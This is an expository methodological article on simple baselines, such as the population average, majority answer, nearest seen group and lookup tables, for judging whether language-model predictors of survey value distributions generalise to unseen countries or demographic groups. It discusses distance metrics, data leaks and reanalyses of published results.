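# Simple baselines for testing whether value-prediction models generalise to unseen demographic groups

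## What value-prediction models claim about groups they have not seen

A value-prediction model estimates how a person or group will answer questions about values and opinions, such as whether religion is important or whether most people can be trusted. Most recent ones are large language models. Some work from a prompt that describes the person or group, and others are fine-tuned (trained further) on past survey answers. Researchers often test these models on held-out groups, which are countries or demographic groups left out of the data used to fit the model. When the predictions for a held-out group are close to the survey results, the model's developers usually conclude that it generalises.

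That conclusion can be wrong, because a baseline, here a simple rule without a language model, may predict a held-out group's values just as accurately while ignoring the group or copying a neighbouring group's values. A model's score on a held-out group is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline's score for comparison.

### Inputs, outputs and users

To predict a group's answers, a model takes a question, its answer options and the group's name, and outputs an answer distribution, which is the share of the group choosing each option. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built such models for countries in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*. One question in their data is how someone from Andorra would describe their interest in politics, and the target is the split among Andorran respondents: 15% very interested, 29% somewhat,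 28% not very and 28% not at all. The researchers take the prediction from the probabilities the model gives to the option letters at the start of its reply, and fine-tuning moves those probabilities towards the survey's shares. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, used much the same method for parts of the US population, such as people in the South.

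Individual-level models take information about one person and predict that person's answer. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, gave two small open models a paragraph about each respondent, built from 20 attributes such as country, age and trade union membership, and asked for one number on the answer scale. Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, trained a model that learns a list of numbers for each respondent from that person's answers to other questions, rather than using a written description. The model learns another list for the survey year and combines both with the text of the question to estimate the probability that the respondent agrees. Averaging individual predictions over a country or demographic group gives a group prediction, so a tester can score either kind of model at group level.

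Survey researchers are the most obvious users. Suh and colleagues suggest using the models to pilot-test a questionnaire, choose which groups to over-sample and try out the analysis code before fieldwork starts. Kim and Lee predict answers for years in which a survey skipped a question, which lets them trace support for same-sex marriage to before the survey data begin. They also predict answers to questions the survey never asked, but with only modest success.

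AI developers have a different reason to care about this work. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber et al., 2026) places it under pluralistic alignment, the effort to make AI reflect a population's differing values instead of one average set. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker et al., 2026) separates three tasks that often go by the same name: adapting to a user from a given country, playing a person from that country, and forecasting how such a person would answer. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match with the survey, GPT-5.4 scored 0.336 when the prompt mentioned the user's country, 0.313 when it asked for role-play and 0.270 when it asked for a forecast. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score hardly changed. Anyone comparing a model with a baseline should therefore settle on the prompt first, and a forecasting prompt is the fairest match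 for the claim being tested.

### The surveys

Four survey programmes supply most of the human answers.

- The World Values Survey (WVS) covers social, political, religious and moral values worldwide, and the 2017–2022 wave that Cao and colleagues used reached over 80,000 people in 66 countries.
- The European Social Survey draws probability samples across Europe and some neighbouring countries, and Wang used its Round 11, with 30 countries.
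- The US General Social Survey has followed American opinion with nationally representative samples since 1972.
- The Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel polls thousands of Americans on changing topics, and Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, turned 15 of its polls into OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions with answers for 60 demographic groups.

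A cell is one group's answers to one question. A test on held-out groups removes all of those groups' cells from the fitting data, and the model then predicts them.

### An example and five ways to score it

The table below gives invented numbers for four countries and two yes/no questions. Countries A, B and C are seen, and D is held out.

| Country | "Religion is important", % yes | "Most people can be trusted", % yes |
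|---|---|---|
| A (seen) | 90 | 10 |
| B (seen) | 80 | 20 |
| C (seen) | 40 | 60 |
| D (held out) | 78 | 22 |

The uniform guess is the least informed prediction possible. It gives every answer option the same share, so here it predicts 50% yes in every cell. For D, it is off by 28 points on both religion (where the actual share is 78%) and trust (22%).

Accuracy has several meanings in this literature. For individuals, it is usually the share of answers the model gets exactly right. For groups, it is the share of questions on which the option with the highest predicted share is the one the group chose most often. Suh and colleagues object that the group version discards most of the distribution. In the example, a prediction of 51% yes on religion and 49% yes on trust has perfect accuracy for D even though it misses both shares by 27 points.

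Total variation distance (TVD) is the share of answers that would have to move to another option to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. If pᵢ is the real share choosing option i and qᵢ the predicted share, then

TVD = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

The uniform guess on D has a TVD of ½ × (0.28 + 0.28) = 0.28 on each question. With two options, TVD equals the gap in the yes share.

Earth mover's distance (EMD), or Wasserstein distance, also counts how far along the scale the answers have to move. Santurkar and colleagues explain the need for it with a scale running from "a great deal" to "not at all". Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal". A model that puts everyone on "a fair amount" and a model that puts everyone on "not at all" both have a TVD of 1, although one is a single step out and the other is at the far end. With N evenly spaced options, and with Pₖ and Qₖ for the real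 and predicted shares choosing option k or anything before it,

EMD = Σ |Pₖ − Qₖ| / (N − 1), summed over k from 1 to N − 1.

On a four-point scale, the two models would score 0.33 and 1. Wedgwood and colleagues use EMD for questions with ordered options and TVD for the rest, which is a sensible default.

Jensen-Shannon similarity (1-JSD) needs more care. Let M be the average of the two distributions, and let KL(P‖M) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ), a standard measure of how far P is from M. Then

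JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

and the similarity score is 1 minus this. The uniform guess on D has a JSD of 0.063, so its similarity is 0.94. A prediction that contains no information about the country or the question, and misses by 28 points each time, thus gets what looks like an excellent mark.

The abbreviation JSD is also ambiguous. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) uses it for the formula above, which is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (2020) uses it for the square root of that formula, the Jensen-Shannon distance. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) also scores similarity as 1 minus the distance. Cao and colleagues cite that work for their own measure but describe theirs as a divergence. Taking the square root lowers the uniform guess's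 score on D from 0.94 to 0.75. Without the root, using natural logarithms instead of base 2 raises the score to 0.96. Scores labelled 1-JSD in two papers are comparable only if the formulas match, so it is safest to score the model and the baseline with the same code.

Correlation measures whether predictions rise and fall with the real answers, but ignores their level and spread. Predictions of 19, 18, 14 and 17.8% for religion in A, B, C and D would correlate perfectly with the real 90, 80, 40 and 78%. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) found a milder form of this problem across the 27 EU member states. Some models kept a meaningful part of the differences between countries, but their country averages could still be wrong. For one outcome, even the correlations were weak, at 0.185 for GPT and 0.193 for Grok.

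All five measures can also miss correlations between answers. A model may predict the support for each of two policies correctly and still miss that supporters of one tend to oppose the other. Williams and colleagues call matching one question at a time "a low bar for success". They found that a model fine-tuned on text from particular groups came closer to single-question distributions than a prompted one, while the prompted one did slightly better on the correlations between questions. Neither got those correlations right. Most claims about held-out groups still rest on matching single questions, and a baseline shows how easy that is in a given test.

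### Why a high score can be cheap

The share of a group giving a certain answer has four parts:

share = overall average + question part + group part + combination part.

The question part exists because some questions draw more agreement than others everywhere. The group part is a group's tendency to answer higher or lower than others on all questions. The combination part is whatever is particular to one group's answers to one question. Only the group and combination parts require knowledge of the group.

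In the example, the overall average is 50% yes. Religion averages 72% across the four countries and trust averages 28%, so each question is 22 points from the overall average. Over eight cells, those squared deviations sum to 8 × 22² = 3,872. The squared distances of all the cells from 50 sum to 6,768, so the question alone explains 57% of the variation. Each country averages exactly 50% over the two questions, so the group part is zero. The remaining 2,896 (43%) comes from the combination of country and question, because C is less religious and more trusting than the other countries.

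Predicting the question average for every country, 72 for religion and 28 for trust, would give a correlation of 0.76 with the real figures without using any information about individual countries. A correlation pooled across questions can therefore look strong just because the questions have different averages. Wang's pooled correlation for the European Social Survey is 0.822, but the median is 0.443 when the correlation is calculated separately for each question.

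Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, found that language models predicted which behaviours a society finds acceptable much better than they predicted how societies differ. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate how acceptable people in each of 90 societies find 150 everyday scenarios, such as laughing or arguing in a particular place, and compared the estimates with ratings from more than 25,000 people. Across the scenarios within a society, the estimates correlated with the ratings at 0.83 to 0.87. Across societies for a single scenario, the same estimates had an average correlation of only 0.23 to 0.33. The within-society correlations mostly reflect how well the models predict which behaviours are acceptable in general, rather than how societies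 differ.

Noise in the survey does not explain the gap. Eriksson and colleagues estimated the highest achievable correlation across societies at about 0.90, and correcting for noise in both the survey data and the models' predictions raised the models' correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40. The samples were not nationally representative and consisted largely of students, but asking GPT-5 about students specifically made little difference. The models did capture some differences between societies, mostly on a few subjects. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.07 for talking.

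Cao and colleagues' results fit the same pattern, though the paper presents them as evidence of generalisation. They fine-tuned models on 46 countries and held out a set of eight African countries and a set of eleven with medium GDP. For one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, fine-tuning raised 1-JSD from 0.650 to 0.881 on the African set and from 0.657 to 0.890 on the medium-GDP set, on questions for which the model had already seen other countries' answers. On new questions, the fine-tuned model scored 0.783 and 0.784 for the two held-out sets, and 0.777 for the countries it had trained on. Training on a country's answers to other questions therefore gave no visible advantage, while training on other countries' answers to the same question raised the score by about 0.1.

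Cao and colleagues also ran a control that replaced the country in each prompt with another chosen at random. On the familiar questions, the fine-tuned model still scored 0.826 and 0.833, keeping about three quarters of the gain from fine-tuning. The drop from 0.881 to 0.826 shows that the model uses the country name, so it has learned something about countries. But a wrong name gives the model false information instead of none, so the control may understate how well a predictor could do from the question alone.

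The same thing happens with individuals. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared language-model predictions for four public datasets with a rule that predicts each person's answer to a question by averaging the other participants' answers. The rule scored higher in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on 100-point accuracy scales. In the largest set of studies, the rule scored 73.3 and a fine-tuned model scored 71.4 on studies held out from the model's training. However, the rule had the advantage of using human answers to the question being tested.

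Ahn and colleagues then subtracted each question's average from both the real answers and the predictions. What remained of the predictions accounted for between 1.8% and 10.8% of the variation in what remained of the answers. This share is small but real, since in one dataset it fell from 4.4% to almost nothing when they gave each person's predictions to somebody else. In another dataset, where the same people had answered the same questions twice, 61% of the variation around the question averages was stable, so there was plenty left to predict. Most of this stable variation was the combination part, people's stable reactions to particular questions, which made up 54.8% of the variation around the averages. People's general tendency to answer high or low made up 6.4%.

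Few published evaluations would have detected this. Among 52 empirical papers that used such predictions, Ahn and colleagues found six that compared the predictions with each participant's own answers over several questions. None of the six reported the question average as a baseline.

When researchers report a reference point, it is sometimes the uniform guess. Suh and colleagues use it as the upper bound on error for their survey of 22 US groups. On OpinionQA, the uniform guess has an EMD of 0.178. Their fine-tuned models reach 0.094 to 0.106, and a fresh sample of the human respondents would reach 0.031. The improvement over the uniform guess is large, but that guess uses no information about the question or the group, so beating it does not show that a model has learned anything about the group. It is also not a true upper bound, because Llama 2 7B scored 0.193 when the prompt introduced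 the group in a first-person sentence.

A model's predictions can also depend strongly on the group and still be wrong about it. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that political views explain about 10% of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles in the General Social Survey, but 60 to 69% in the models' simulated answers. Eriksson and colleagues found that differences between societies were instead too small, less than half as large in the estimates as in the survey. The two findings are compatible because, if simulated members of a group nearly all give the same answer, group membership will explain most of the variation even when the groups are too close together. Clear differences between a model's predictions for two groups are therefore weak evidence that those predictions are accurate.

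A tester needs rules that use the question, and in some cases a little cheap information about the group, and nothing more. The model's error relative to theirs can then be expressed as a skill score. The four main baselines are:

- **Population average:** predict the mean answer distribution of the seen groups on each question, unchanged, for every held-out group.
- **Majority answer:** predict the single most common answer to each question for everyone.
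- **Nearest seen group:** copy the answers of the seen group most like the held-out one, using a rule fixed in advance.
- **Lookup table:** predict the usual answers of people with the same attributes, taken from survey data (a demographic lookup table) or from general beliefs about groups (a stereotype table).

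## Deciding what information each baseline may use

The population average needs other groups' answers to the same question, and the nearest-seen-group rule needs those of the most similar seen group. The baselines a tester can compute therefore depend on which answers the test withholds. The first step, before scoring anything, is to record which groups, questions and respondents are missing from the fitting data, and which survey answers reached the model through fine-tuning or its prompt.

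A claim that a model "generalises" can cover several tests. Suh and colleagues, for example, report that their fine-tuned models generalise to unseen subpopulations, new survey waves and different survey families. A baseline can use the population average for an unseen subpopulation, but a new wave or survey may contain questions that nobody in the fitting data has answered, so no average would be available for them.

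| Split | Population average and majority answer | Nearest seen group | Demographic lookup table | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New group, known question | Yes, from the seen groups | Yes | Yes, if the tester knows the new group's mix of age, education and so on | Not needed |
| Known group, new question | No | No | No | The group's answers to the most similar old question, or its average over the topic |
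| New group, new question | No | No | No | The same two rules, applied to the seen groups' answers |
| New individual in a known group, known question | Yes | Rarely useful, since the person's own group has answered | Yes | Not needed |

A question is "known" if somebody in the fitting data answered it. If other groups answered it but the target group did not, the case belongs in the first row. The uniform guess and the stereotype table use no survey answers, so they are available in every row.

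The last row is the easiest to mistake for a test on new groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* fits its baselines on half of the respondents and scores them on people from the other half. This is a sound test of predicting new individuals, but a good score is little evidence of how well a baseline would predict a country or group that the survey did not cover.

### The matched-information rule

A baseline meant to test whether a model has learned something beyond its data should use the same survey answers that the model had, and no others. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, applied this rule to models fine-tuned on a small sample of answers to the target question. Their baseline used the sample itself as the prediction. Over five surveys, it had an average EMD of 0.135 (not rescaled to run from 0 to 1). Ordinary fine-tuning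 gave 0.121 and 0.119 for two Qwen3 models and 0.139 for Llama 3 8B, so the Llama model was less accurate than the sample it was trained on. The paper's own fine-tuning method did better, at 0.103 to 0.113.

Huang and colleagues note that earlier work often ignored this baseline. Yet their own comparison on the country splits of Cao and colleagues includes no equivalent baseline, even for new countries answering known questions, where they could have used the average of the training countries.

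A simple way to record what information the model has is to assign it an access level. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes low access (only data from outside the target survey), mid access (outside data plus the true demographics of the people in the target survey) and high access (part of the target survey). Comparing a low-access model with a high-access baseline may still be worthwhile, but it answers a different question, discussed at the end of this section.

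### Questions that nobody has answered

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, trained models on 174 questions from two Pew waves and tested them on 65 new questions from a later wave. For the new questions, they computed the population average from the later wave's answers and labelled it an oracle, meaning that it uses information no forecaster would have. The oracle's average JSD was 0.0062, against 0.0309 for the best trained model. A prediction with the right question average and no knowledge of groups would therefore have beaten every trained model on this measure. This does not show that a simple rule would have won, because nobody could have applied the rule in time.

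A usable baseline has to rely on old questions. It could copy the answers to the old question whose text is most similar to the new one, or average the answers to all old questions on the same topic.

Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, tried both on an annual survey of Baltimore City and Baltimore County. They created one simulated respondent for each of 1,271 people in the 2025 wave by giving GPT-4.1 that person's profile and answers to 258 questions. They then asked the simulated respondents 22 questions introduced in 2026. They preregistered the predictions in July, before the 1,161 respondents to the new wave had answered, so the model could not have memorised the results.

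The scores below are rank correlations, which compare the predicted order of the questions with the real one. A score of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Quantity used to rank the questions | GPT-4.1 | Most similar 2025 question | Topic average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Variance of answers | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| City–county difference | 0.88 | 0.21 | −0.05 |
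| Black–White difference | 0.68 | 0.40 | −0.03 |
| Full-time–unemployed difference | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Conservative–liberal difference | 0.08 | 0.35 | −0.07 |

GPT-4.1 was far ahead on the mean answers and on the difference between city and county. Its predicted means correlated with those of the similar-question baseline at only 0.37, so it was not simply copying the most similar question. That baseline did better on variance, because the simulated respondents agreed with one another too much. It also did better on the conservative–liberal difference, but that ranking was mostly noise, since two random halves of the human respondents matched each other at only 0.35. With 22 questions, all these figures are uncertain. The 95% interval for GPT-4.1's 0.71 runs from 0.34 to 0.90.

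Bafna and colleagues added the two baselines after the preregistered analysis and call them crude. Their similarity measure counts shared words, and they did not align the answer scales. The rule chose a question about religious attendance as the match for four questions about how often people walk, cycle, drive or take public transport, and a question about gender as the match for one about where people would prefer to live in three years. For 13 of the 22 questions, the best match had a similarity score of 0.21 or less out of 1. A mean copied from such a match is close to arbitrary, so beating 0.22 is a weak test. A better version would compare meanings instead of words, recode the scales so that high values mean the same thing, and use the topic average when no old question is close.

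Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, built a stronger similarity rule for individuals. Using two surveys about vehicles, they gave the rule and three language models the same 20%, 50% or 80% of each person's answers. For each hidden question, the rule turns every possible answer into a sentence, converts the sentence into an embedding (a list of numbers representing its meaning), and picks the answer closest to one the person has already given. On the survey about automated driving, all three models beat the rule at every level. On the survey about light electric vehicles, none beat it with 20% of answers known, two did with 50%, and one did with 80%.

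When even old questions don't help, a tester can run the same model without naming the group in the prompt. Lee and colleagues did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, once naming only the country and once adding a demographic attribute such as sex. Adding the attribute lowered the average TVD from 0.160 to 0.151 on the General Social Survey, but raised it from 0.173 to 0.178 on one of the OpinionQA polls. Both runs draw on what the model learned about the question in training, so the difference between their scores measures what the group description adds.

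### Leaks

A leak gives a predictor access to answers that the test was meant to withhold. It can favour the model or the baseline, and a tester needs to know which before interpreting the result.

The commonest leak in a baseline is a national or global figure that includes the held-out group. Let g be the group's answer distribution, r the distribution for everyone else, and w the group's weight in the overall figure. The baseline then predicts wg + (1 − w)r, and its difference from the truth is

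wg + (1 − w)r − g = (1 − w)(r − g).

The leak therefore reduces the baseline's error by a fraction w, whether the measure is TVD or EMD. In the four-country example, countries A, B and C average 70% yes on religion, which is 8 points below D's 78%. Including D raises the average to 72% and cuts the error by a quarter, to 6 points. If the held-out group is women and the figure covers all adults, the error falls by about half.

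Including a group in its own average barely changes the baseline's accuracy when there are many small groups. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) averaged up to 687 demographic groups, then repeated the calculation with each group left out of its own average. Accuracy changed by less than 0.0003 overall and by at most 0.005 within subsets such as a single country or age band. A tester should still leave the group out, since doing so has no downside.

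Overlapping groups cause a less obvious leak. Suppose a test withholds women's answers but the fitting data include figures for men and for all adults. If 60% of all adults and 50% of men say yes, and half of adults are women, then 70% of women must say yes, so a predictor could calculate the withheld figure exactly. Even when an exact calculation isn't possible, women's answers are still included in the figures for Democrats, graduates and people under 30. Countries rarely overlap this way, which makes them cleaner held-out groups.

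The same people can also appear in several waves of a panel. Ma and colleagues assigned each person to training or testing by panel identifier, so nobody was in the training data for one wave and the test data for another. But on the familiar questions, they compared predictions with answer distributions that included the respondents used for training, which favours any method that fits the training answers closely.

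A nearest seen group is a fair baseline only if the tester chooses it without looking at the test answers. In the example, copying A, B or C would miss D by 12, 2 or 38 points on religion. A tester who picks B because it fits best has used D's answers, so the 2-point error doesn't measure how well the rule would predict a new country. Trying several definitions of "nearest" and reporting the best one has the same flaw.

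A test question can repeat an earlier one under a new title, which leaks the answer if the prompt includes the respondent's earlier answer. Bafna and colleagues had set aside six questions about transport problems, which their preregistration described as related to older ones but not identical. The wording and answer options turned out to be the same as in 2025, and every simulated respondent with a valid 2025 answer in its prompt repeated it exactly. Adding these six questions to the other 22 would have raised the correlation for mean answers from 0.71 to 0.86.

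Leakage from pretraining data is the hardest to rule out. Leaving a country out of fine-tuning does not remove its published survey results from a language model's pretraining text. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl's two surveys, one on automated driving and one on light electric vehicles, offer some evidence that this matters, because only the automated-driving data are public. With 20% or 50% of answers known, all three language models did better on the public survey, while the similarity rules did about equally well on both. Memorised answers would explain this, but so would the larger amount of published research on automated driving.

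If predictions are registered before fieldwork, the answers being tested cannot be in the model's training data, though earlier answers to the same questions may be. Ten of the 22 Baltimore questions had appeared in the 2024 wave. When Bafna and colleagues excluded those ten, the correlation for mean answers rose to 0.80, so memorised answers from the earlier wave do not explain the model's success.

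A leaked national figure or a neighbour chosen with hindsight favours the baseline, so a model that still wins has passed a harder test than intended. Leaks in the model's pretraining data favour the model, so they make its wins less convincing and any win for the baseline more convincing.

### Is the comparison fair to a zero-shot model?

A zero-shot model makes predictions without training on examples of the task. Comparing it with a baseline built from real answers to the same question seems unfair, because the baseline uses a kind of data that the model doesn't have. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, call this a "fundamental information asymmetry". They used a Taiwanese election survey to predict individuals' answers to 14 questions from their demographics and their answers to 28 others. The best zero-shot model was right 52.1% of the time.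 A random forest, a standard machine-learning method, was right 58.3% of the time after training on about 960 respondents from the same survey. Ku and colleagues treat the random forest as an upper bound and consider the small gap the more notable result.

The objection is reasonable for the random forest but weaker for the majority answer, which scored 46.6%. The language models were zero-shot in the sense that they had no examples of individual respondents, but their prompts included population-level answer distributions to give them realistic base rates. Their lead of up to 5.5 points over the majority answer therefore comes from a fairly even comparison. The objection does not apply to a model fine-tuned on the seen groups' answers, because a baseline built from those answers has no extra information.

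A truly zero-shot model has none of the survey answers that the baseline uses, so the comparison supports only a limited conclusion. It shows which predictor to use when those answers exist, since someone who has them gains nothing by ignoring them to be fair to the model. A loss does not show that the model has no information about the group, because it may have come close to the baseline's performance without any of its data. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* treats its own supervised models this way, as a reference for what respondents' characteristics can predict once there are real answers to learn from.

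A language model's knowledge can be measured by how many survey answers a conventional model needs to predict equally well. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, predicted how Americans rate their own health from characteristics such as age, income and education. GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated with the real answers at 0.443 without any training on this question. A conventional model reached 0.33 after training on 100 people's answers, 0.46 after 1,000 and 0.49 after 5,000, so on this question it would need somewhat fewer than 1,000 answers to match GPT-5-mini. The language model would therefore save a lot of data collection for a researcher with a new question and no data, but it wouldn't help one who already has 5,000 responses.

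## The population average: predicting the same answers for every group

The population average is the simplest baseline that uses survey answers. It predicts the same answers for every group, so a model that has learned something about held-out groups ought to beat it.

If pᵢ(g) is the share of group g that chose option i, and G seen groups answered the question, the predicted share for option i is

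qᵢ = (1/G) Σ pᵢ(g), summed over the G seen groups.

In the four-country example, A, B and C average (90 + 80 + 40)/3 = 70% yes on religion and (10 + 20 + 60)/3 = 30% yes on trust. Country D's real figures are 78% and 22%, so the population average is off by 8 percentage points on each question, compared with 28 for the uniform guess. The population average has a TVD of 0.08 and a 1-JSD of 0.994.

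The average should cover only the seen groups that answered the question, and it should drop refusals and similar options wherever the model's targets drop them. Small gaps in the data are normal. Cao and colleagues train on 46 countries and 150 questions, which would give 6,900 country-question pairs, but their training set has 6,841.

### Weighting the groups

The formula gives every group equal weight. The main alternative is to weight groups by population, which estimates how a person drawn at random from all of them would answer. The choice matters when one large group's answers are unusual. If A and B have 10 million people each and C has 80 million, the averages become 49% for religion and 51% for trust, and the error for D rises from 8 points to 29. If A has the 80 million instead, the averages are 84% and 16%, and the error is 6 points.

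For countries, equal weights are the better default. If a test gives every held-out country the same weight in the final score, the baseline should also weight the training countries equally. With population weights, China would make up roughly a third of the average over Cao and colleagues' training countries, and the baseline's score would mostly reflect whether held-out countries resemble a few very large ones.

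*Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) also weights countries equally, so that national sample sizes do not affect the average. Pooling all respondents would unintentionally weight countries by sample size. In the paper's World Values Survey data, the US sample has 2,596 people and the Argentine sample has 1,003, so a pooled average would give the United States 2.6 times Argentina's influence.

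Population weights are easier to defend for demographic groups within one country, because they reproduce the national figure, which the European model discussed later uses as its reference. The tester still has to remove the held-out group from that figure.

Surveys also supply weights for individual respondents, which correct for some kinds of people being more likely to take part. These weights may matter little here. Chae and colleagues found that applying them changed the average divergence of six countries from their common mean by 0.8%. A tester should still decide how to handle both kinds of weighting before scoring.

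### How accurate the average can be

Chae and colleagues' results include a baseline, although they did not set out to test one. They used six World Values Survey questions, on subjects such as abortion, happiness and national pride, and six countries: Argentina, Australia, Germany, India, Kenya and the United States. Four open-weight models simulated 300 respondents per country under each of three prompts. One prompt gave only the country, one gave a short character sketch, and one gave a long profile with details such as occupation, personality and religion.

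To see how their measures react when differences between countries disappear, they replaced every country's real answers with the equal-weight average, which is the same as predicting that average for each country. The mean JSD was 0.022, a similarity of 0.978. The twelve combinations of model and prompt had JSDs from 0.085 to 0.402, and their median of 0.235 was more than ten times the average's JSD.

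The average used to predict each country included that country's own answers, which makes the baseline look better than it should. With six equally weighted countries, leaving the target out makes every gap between a country's answers and the average 6/5 as large. The average's EMD (not rescaled to run from 0 to 1) would rise from 0.335 to 0.402. JSD grows roughly with the square of the gap, so it would rise to about 0.032. The condition with the lowest JSD, Qwen3.5-27B with the long profiles, had an EMD of 0.486 and a JSD of 0.085. The average would still do better on both, though by much less on EMD.

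The models had no survey answers to learn from and are small by current standards, so these results are weak evidence of what a fine-tuned model could do. But they show how little a distance score may depend on differences between countries. When Chae and colleagues shrank every country's departure from the average by a fifth, the JSD was only 0.001, about 0.5% of the typical model's error. Getting a question's overall level wrong raises the JSD far more. A method can therefore score well by moving all its predictions towards a sensible average. Qwen3.5-27B had its lowest JSD with the long profiles, yet the divergence among its simulated countries was only 27% of that among the real ones.

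### How much fine-tuning gains without the right country

Cao and colleagues' main results do not include a population average. The closest substitute is the control described earlier, with a random country name in each prompt. For Llama 3 8B Instruct on the eight African countries and familiar questions, the share of the 1-JSD gain that remains without the right country is

(0.826 − 0.650) / (0.881 − 0.650) = 0.176 / 0.231 = 76%.

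The result is nearly the same when measured with EMD. Fine-tuning reduced the error from 0.139 to 0.060. With a random name, the error was 0.077, so 0.062 of the 0.079 improvement remained, or 78%.

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned seven models, and the share varies between them. The table covers the African countries and familiar questions. Its first three numeric columns are 1-JSD scores.

| Model | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned, random country | Fine-tuned, right country | Gain kept (1-JSD) | Gain kept (EMD) |
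|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 0.754 | 0.829 | 0.859 | 71% | 81% |
| Vicuna 1.5 13B | 0.756 | 0.820 | 0.869 | 57% | 58% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.768 | 0.823 | 0.858 | 61% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 | 76% | 78% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 0.645 | 0.764 | 0.781 | 88% | 84% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 0.716 | 0.784 | 0.816 | 68% | 54% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 0.683 | 0.789 | 0.821 | 77% | 89% |

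On 1-JSD, Vicuna 1.5 13B gives the strongest evidence of country knowledge, but more than half of its gain remains even when the country name is wrong. The percentages for the Qwen models are less reliable. The 14B version's EMD gain is only 0.013, so rounding alone could change its percentage by several points. The 7B and 14B versions also score higher on new questions than on familiar ones for both sets of held-out countries, whereas the Llama and Vicuna models score higher on familiar questions.

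For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the shares for the medium-GDP countries are almost identical, at 76% on 1-JSD and 78% on EMD. The confirmation is not fully independent, because Nigeria and Morocco belong to both sets.

Cao and colleagues interpret the control differently. Because a random name lowers the scores of the fine-tuned models more than those of the zero-shot ones, they conclude that fine-tuning makes models more sensitive to the country rather than only teaching them the usual answers to each question. They report drops of 16.7% for the fine-tuned models and 3.7% for the zero-shot ones, but their detailed results imply drops of about 2.6 and 0.5 points of 1-JSD per model, averaged over all the test sets. The published percentages are closer to the sums over the seven models, 18.5 and 3.6 points.

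The direction of their claim holds either way. To measure the size of the effect, we can compare how much naming the right country improves the score before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 0.650 with the right African country and 0.626 with a random one, a difference of 0.024. Afterwards the difference was 0.055. Fine-tuning raised the score by 0.231 with the right country and by 0.200 with a random one. By this measure, greater sensitivity to the country accounts for 0.031 of the 0.231 gain, or 13%.

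Cao and colleagues also found that all the models' predictions for the same question varied less from country to country than the survey answers did, whether or not the models were fine-tuned. Fine-tuning slightly increased the variation for Llama 3 8B, whose predictions had been almost uniform across countries. It reduced the variation for the Instruct version, and the two models ended up with similar amounts of variation.

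### Why a random country is a weak reference

A wrong country name gives the model false information instead of none. The control's random names come from the whole World Values Survey, so most are training countries. If the prompt contains "Japan" when the target is Kenya, the model will tend to produce answers like Japan's. The control is therefore close to copying a country at random, which is usually worse than predicting the average of all the countries.

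The reason is convexity. A distance d is convex if the distance from the truth p to the mean of several predictions is never more than the mean of their separate distances:

d(p, mean of q₁, …, qₙ) ≤ mean of d(p, q₁), …, d(p, qₙ).

TVD, EMD and JSD all have this property. In the example, copying A, B or C at random misses D's religion figure by 17.3 points on average. The population average misses by 8 points, because A and B are too high, C is too low, and the errors partly cancel. The difference is proportionally larger on JSD, at 0.044 for a random country and 0.006 for the average, because JSD rises disproportionately with large misses such as C's. When the seen countries' figures are all too high or all too low, no errors cancel, and the two strategies have the same average TVD on a yes/no question.

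For a fine-tuned model, the inequality implies that the mean of its predictions over all the country names would score at least as well as the random-name control does on average. A tester with access to the model can compute this mean by running each question once per name. The true average of the training countries' answers would probably also beat the control, but this is not guaranteed, because a model's predictions do not match the survey exactly.

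The square root of JSD is not always convex, so the earlier doubt about which formula Cao and colleagues used also matters here. This does not affect EMD, which gave the slightly higher share of 78% for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

A predictor without any country information could therefore probably score higher than 0.826. If so, the country name contributes less than the remaining 24% of the gain.

### The average in Cao and colleagues' appendix

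An appendix to the paper reports a population average called Avg_Culture. For familiar questions, it is the mean answer distribution of all the training countries, and for new questions, a uniform distribution. On familiar questions, it scored 0.509 for the African countries and 0.518 for the medium-GDP ones. A second baseline used text embeddings to find the most similar training question and country, and copied their answers. It scored 0.518 and 0.541 on the same groups. Cao and colleagues conclude that all the baselines do substantially worse than fine-tuning.

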